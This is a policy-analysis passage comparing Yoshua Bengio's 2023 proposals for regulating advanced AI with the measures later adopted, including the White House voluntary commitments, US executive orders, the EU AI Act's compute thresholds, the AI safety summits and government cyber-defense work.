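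LawZero has the independence and safety mission of the 2023 design, but it is a single lab, so it lacks the protection Bengio expected from having several. He had wanted governments to provide most of the money, but LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and funders concerned with existential risk, according to Fortune (2026). By his estimate, $30 million pays for about 18 months of basic research, while the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year. LawZero's task is also narrower. A guardrail protects people only from systems whose operators install it, and the terrorists and careless developers in Bengio's argument for a Plan B may not install one. He still wants the wider effort, and in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) he argued that societies should manage the technology together.

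No AI agency with the IAEA's powers exists. The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government's English version kept "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

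Under the announced terms, neither country declares its chips or admits inspectors, and no board hears complaints. The channel is much closer to the incident notices that Klyman and Piliero had recommended, although the announcement does not specify what either side must report. The channel provides no defenses, but it could be useful to a network like Bengio's, which would need a quick way to warn other governments about a rogue system. The channel also includes China, which his coalition of democracies would leave out.

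## What governments and companies adopted

Three months before D'Agostino's interview with him appeared, Bengio asked for mandatory standards "beyond voluntary guidelines" in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a US Senate hearing on July 25. He wanted independent auditors to check advanced systems and governments to make it a crime to develop or release any with dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to document their safety work before training a model, before releasing it and afterward. They would also have to register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and get a license to work with the most capable ones.

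Bengio called for a treaty and a UN agency like the IAEA, which would align the rules across countries, and for trade barriers to put pressure on countries that fell short. He also asked for open research on AI safety and immediate spending on secure laboratories to develop countermeasures. The idea for these laboratories became the humanity defense organization in the interview.

Bengio wanted strict requirements, or a ban, on very advanced AI built with methods that may give a system its own goals, until there was clear evidence of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. His request looks more radical now than it did then, because companies have made this method a standard part of training their leading models and none of the main measures adopted since restricts it. He also recommended Canada's proposed AI law as a model because it set broad aims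 and left the details to regulators, who could revise them quickly. That bill died in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament.

### The companies' promises to the White House

Four days before the hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, guard unreleased models against theft, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to publish what their models could and could not do. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. By October, 15 companies had signed up, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023).

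The White House set up no official check on whether the companies kept these promises, and breaking them carried no penalty. Wang and colleagues later scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), but could use only information the companies had made public. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised the administration for recognizing the need to act. By Bengio's standards, the commitments were a weak start. Outside testing resembles the independent audits he wanted, but each company could choose its testers and decide what to show them. The companies also promised to look for dangers, but did not promise to hold back a model if they found any.

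### The US executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, made part of this a legal duty. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), and how they protected those weights.

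Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Anyone who willfully withholds information required under that law risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives. The order only required companies to report. It set no minimum result for the safety tests and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

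Gary Marcus assessed the order for the Bulletin that week, calling it a great start that perhaps did not go far enough and warning that "companies will poke for loopholes and surely find them." He also posted an essay on his own site under almost the same headline, *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*. He had seen only the White House's summary when he wrote it, and some of his questions were resolved in the full text. He wondered whether the reporting rule covered only military purchases, and who would decide which models were risky enough. The rule covered companies in general, and which models they had to report depended on the amount of computing power.

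The engineer Missy Cummings pointed out to Marcus that many AI systems, including some driverless cars, are not foundation models. The final text does little to address such systems. Its threshold covers "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a driving system could be dangerous with far less training.

Marcus's main objection also holds for the final text. Under the order, a company could release a model it knew to be dangerous as long as it told the government. Marcus wanted something like the approval process for medicines, in which a company has to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. He asked for review by independent scientists, which is close to what Bengio had asked the Senate for.

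Scientific American quoted one expert who supported starting with reports, since officials cannot write sensible rules for models they know nothing about. It also quoted Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who expected the standards for AI that the government buys to spread to the private sector. Both benefits depended on the order lasting some years.

President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent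 reporting rule in 2024 but had not finalized it. Bengio had asked for legislation, which a new president cannot repeal by executive order.

In June 2026 Trump signed another measure on AI, an order that NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described as a shift from a hands-off approach. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. The decision depends on how well a model performs in classified tests of its cyber capabilities, not on a fixed computing threshold.

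In one respect this is closer to Bengio's request than Biden's order was, because government experts can examine the model themselves. But companies may refuse, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short. Bills before Congress would make some testing mandatory. According to the same Congressional Research Service analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and it did this without a licensing system. Under such a system, companies would at least know in advance what conditions a model had to meet.

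### The EU AI Act and the two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is much stricter. Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Some exemptions apply to open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, the company must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

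The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. The Commission can also put a model there because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute, and can change the threshold as the technology improves. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or the company knows that it will. The company may argue that the model does not belong in the category.

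The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A model trained mostly on ordinary text with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the EU's threshold but half the main US one. In the EU, its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Under Biden's order, the developer would not have had to report the model. But if the training data had been mainly biological sequences, the model would have been at 500 times the lower US threshold.

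The US government might still have learned about the computers, because owners had to report any cluster theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster could have trained this model in just under six days, and its owner would not have had to report the model itself. A cluster a tenth as fast would have taken about 58 days, and nobody would have had to report anything.

No company faced both sets of duties at the same time. The US order ended in January 2025 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2 of that year, so there were more than six months when neither applied.

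Better algorithms also weaken these thresholds, as they would weaken limits on chips. Suppose training a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations today and a better method halves that. The new model would be just as capable, but at 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations it would fall below the US threshold. The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities.

Even so, the EU's rules fall short of Bengio's list. A company must notify the Commission but needs no license, and it can release a model without waiting for approval. Bengio wanted checks to begin before training, but the rules apply to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally can fall largely outside them. He had some influence on how the rules work in practice, as one of the chairs who drafted the code of practice. Companies can follow the code to show they comply, but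 Meta declined to sign it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but most of the delay concerns other parts of the law. The biggest change, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postpones the rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new date for those uses as December 2, 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

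The amendment gave makers of frontier models little relief. The 10²⁵ threshold did not change, the Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026 as planned, and the AI Office gained a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026.

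### Bletchley and the later summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The G7 countries had announced a code of conduct for AI earlier that week, as the Atlantic Council noted, and Biden had issued his order two days before the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate in identifying the risks. The declaration created no duties, so there was nothing to enforce. Marcus had worried about this beforehand and wanted concrete action instead of "another position paper". He also thought the summit focused too much on long-term risk.

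The testing institutes have mattered more than the declaration. At the summit, Britain turned its AI task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Bengio had praised the task force in his testimony as a good way to begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists similar bodies in the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence. Bengio chaired the report, and people from 33 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition.

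The British and American institutes can test a company's model before release only if the company agrees. The US institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other leading developers. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses its pre-release testing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That focus covers much of Bengio's concern about misuse but fits his fear of losing control of AI less well.

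At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those limits, a commitment that was missing in 2023. Companies have since loosened some of their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported on critics who cited that decision against the company.

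A company that stops alone may just fall behind a less careful rival, which is a serious argument for such changes. But the same risk makes voluntary promises unreliable where they matter most, and it supports Bengio's request for rules that bind all competitors at once.

The summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* described a change from a safety-only approach to one that also included economic growth. The theme of the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, was the impact of AI.

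Britain now wants to bring control of AI back to the center of these talks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China. Bengio's list also included independent checks, but the compact is so far only a proposal, without the treaty or UN agency he asked for. Britain has no dedicated AI law, so it would be asking other governments to accept principles that it has not yet written into its own law.

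### Government work on defenses

None of these measures set up the countermeasure laboratories that Bengio described to the Senate. The closest provision in Biden's order instructed the defense and homeland security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The order also called for a system to screen purchases of synthetic DNA and directed agencies that fund biological research to make using the system a condition of their grants. Such screening could help prevent a dangerous purchase, whether by a person or an AI system.

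Trump's 2026 order goes further on cybersecurity. It directs agencies to expand AI-based defensive tools, extend cyber services to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure, and create a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of these measures, and that a central store of sensitive information would attract attackers. Bengio's secret laboratories would also attract them.

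Work like this would help somewhat against a rogue AI, because no attacker can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. But it is a national program meant mainly to protect American networks. The government also runs it, which Bengio had wanted to avoid for fear of abuse. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".
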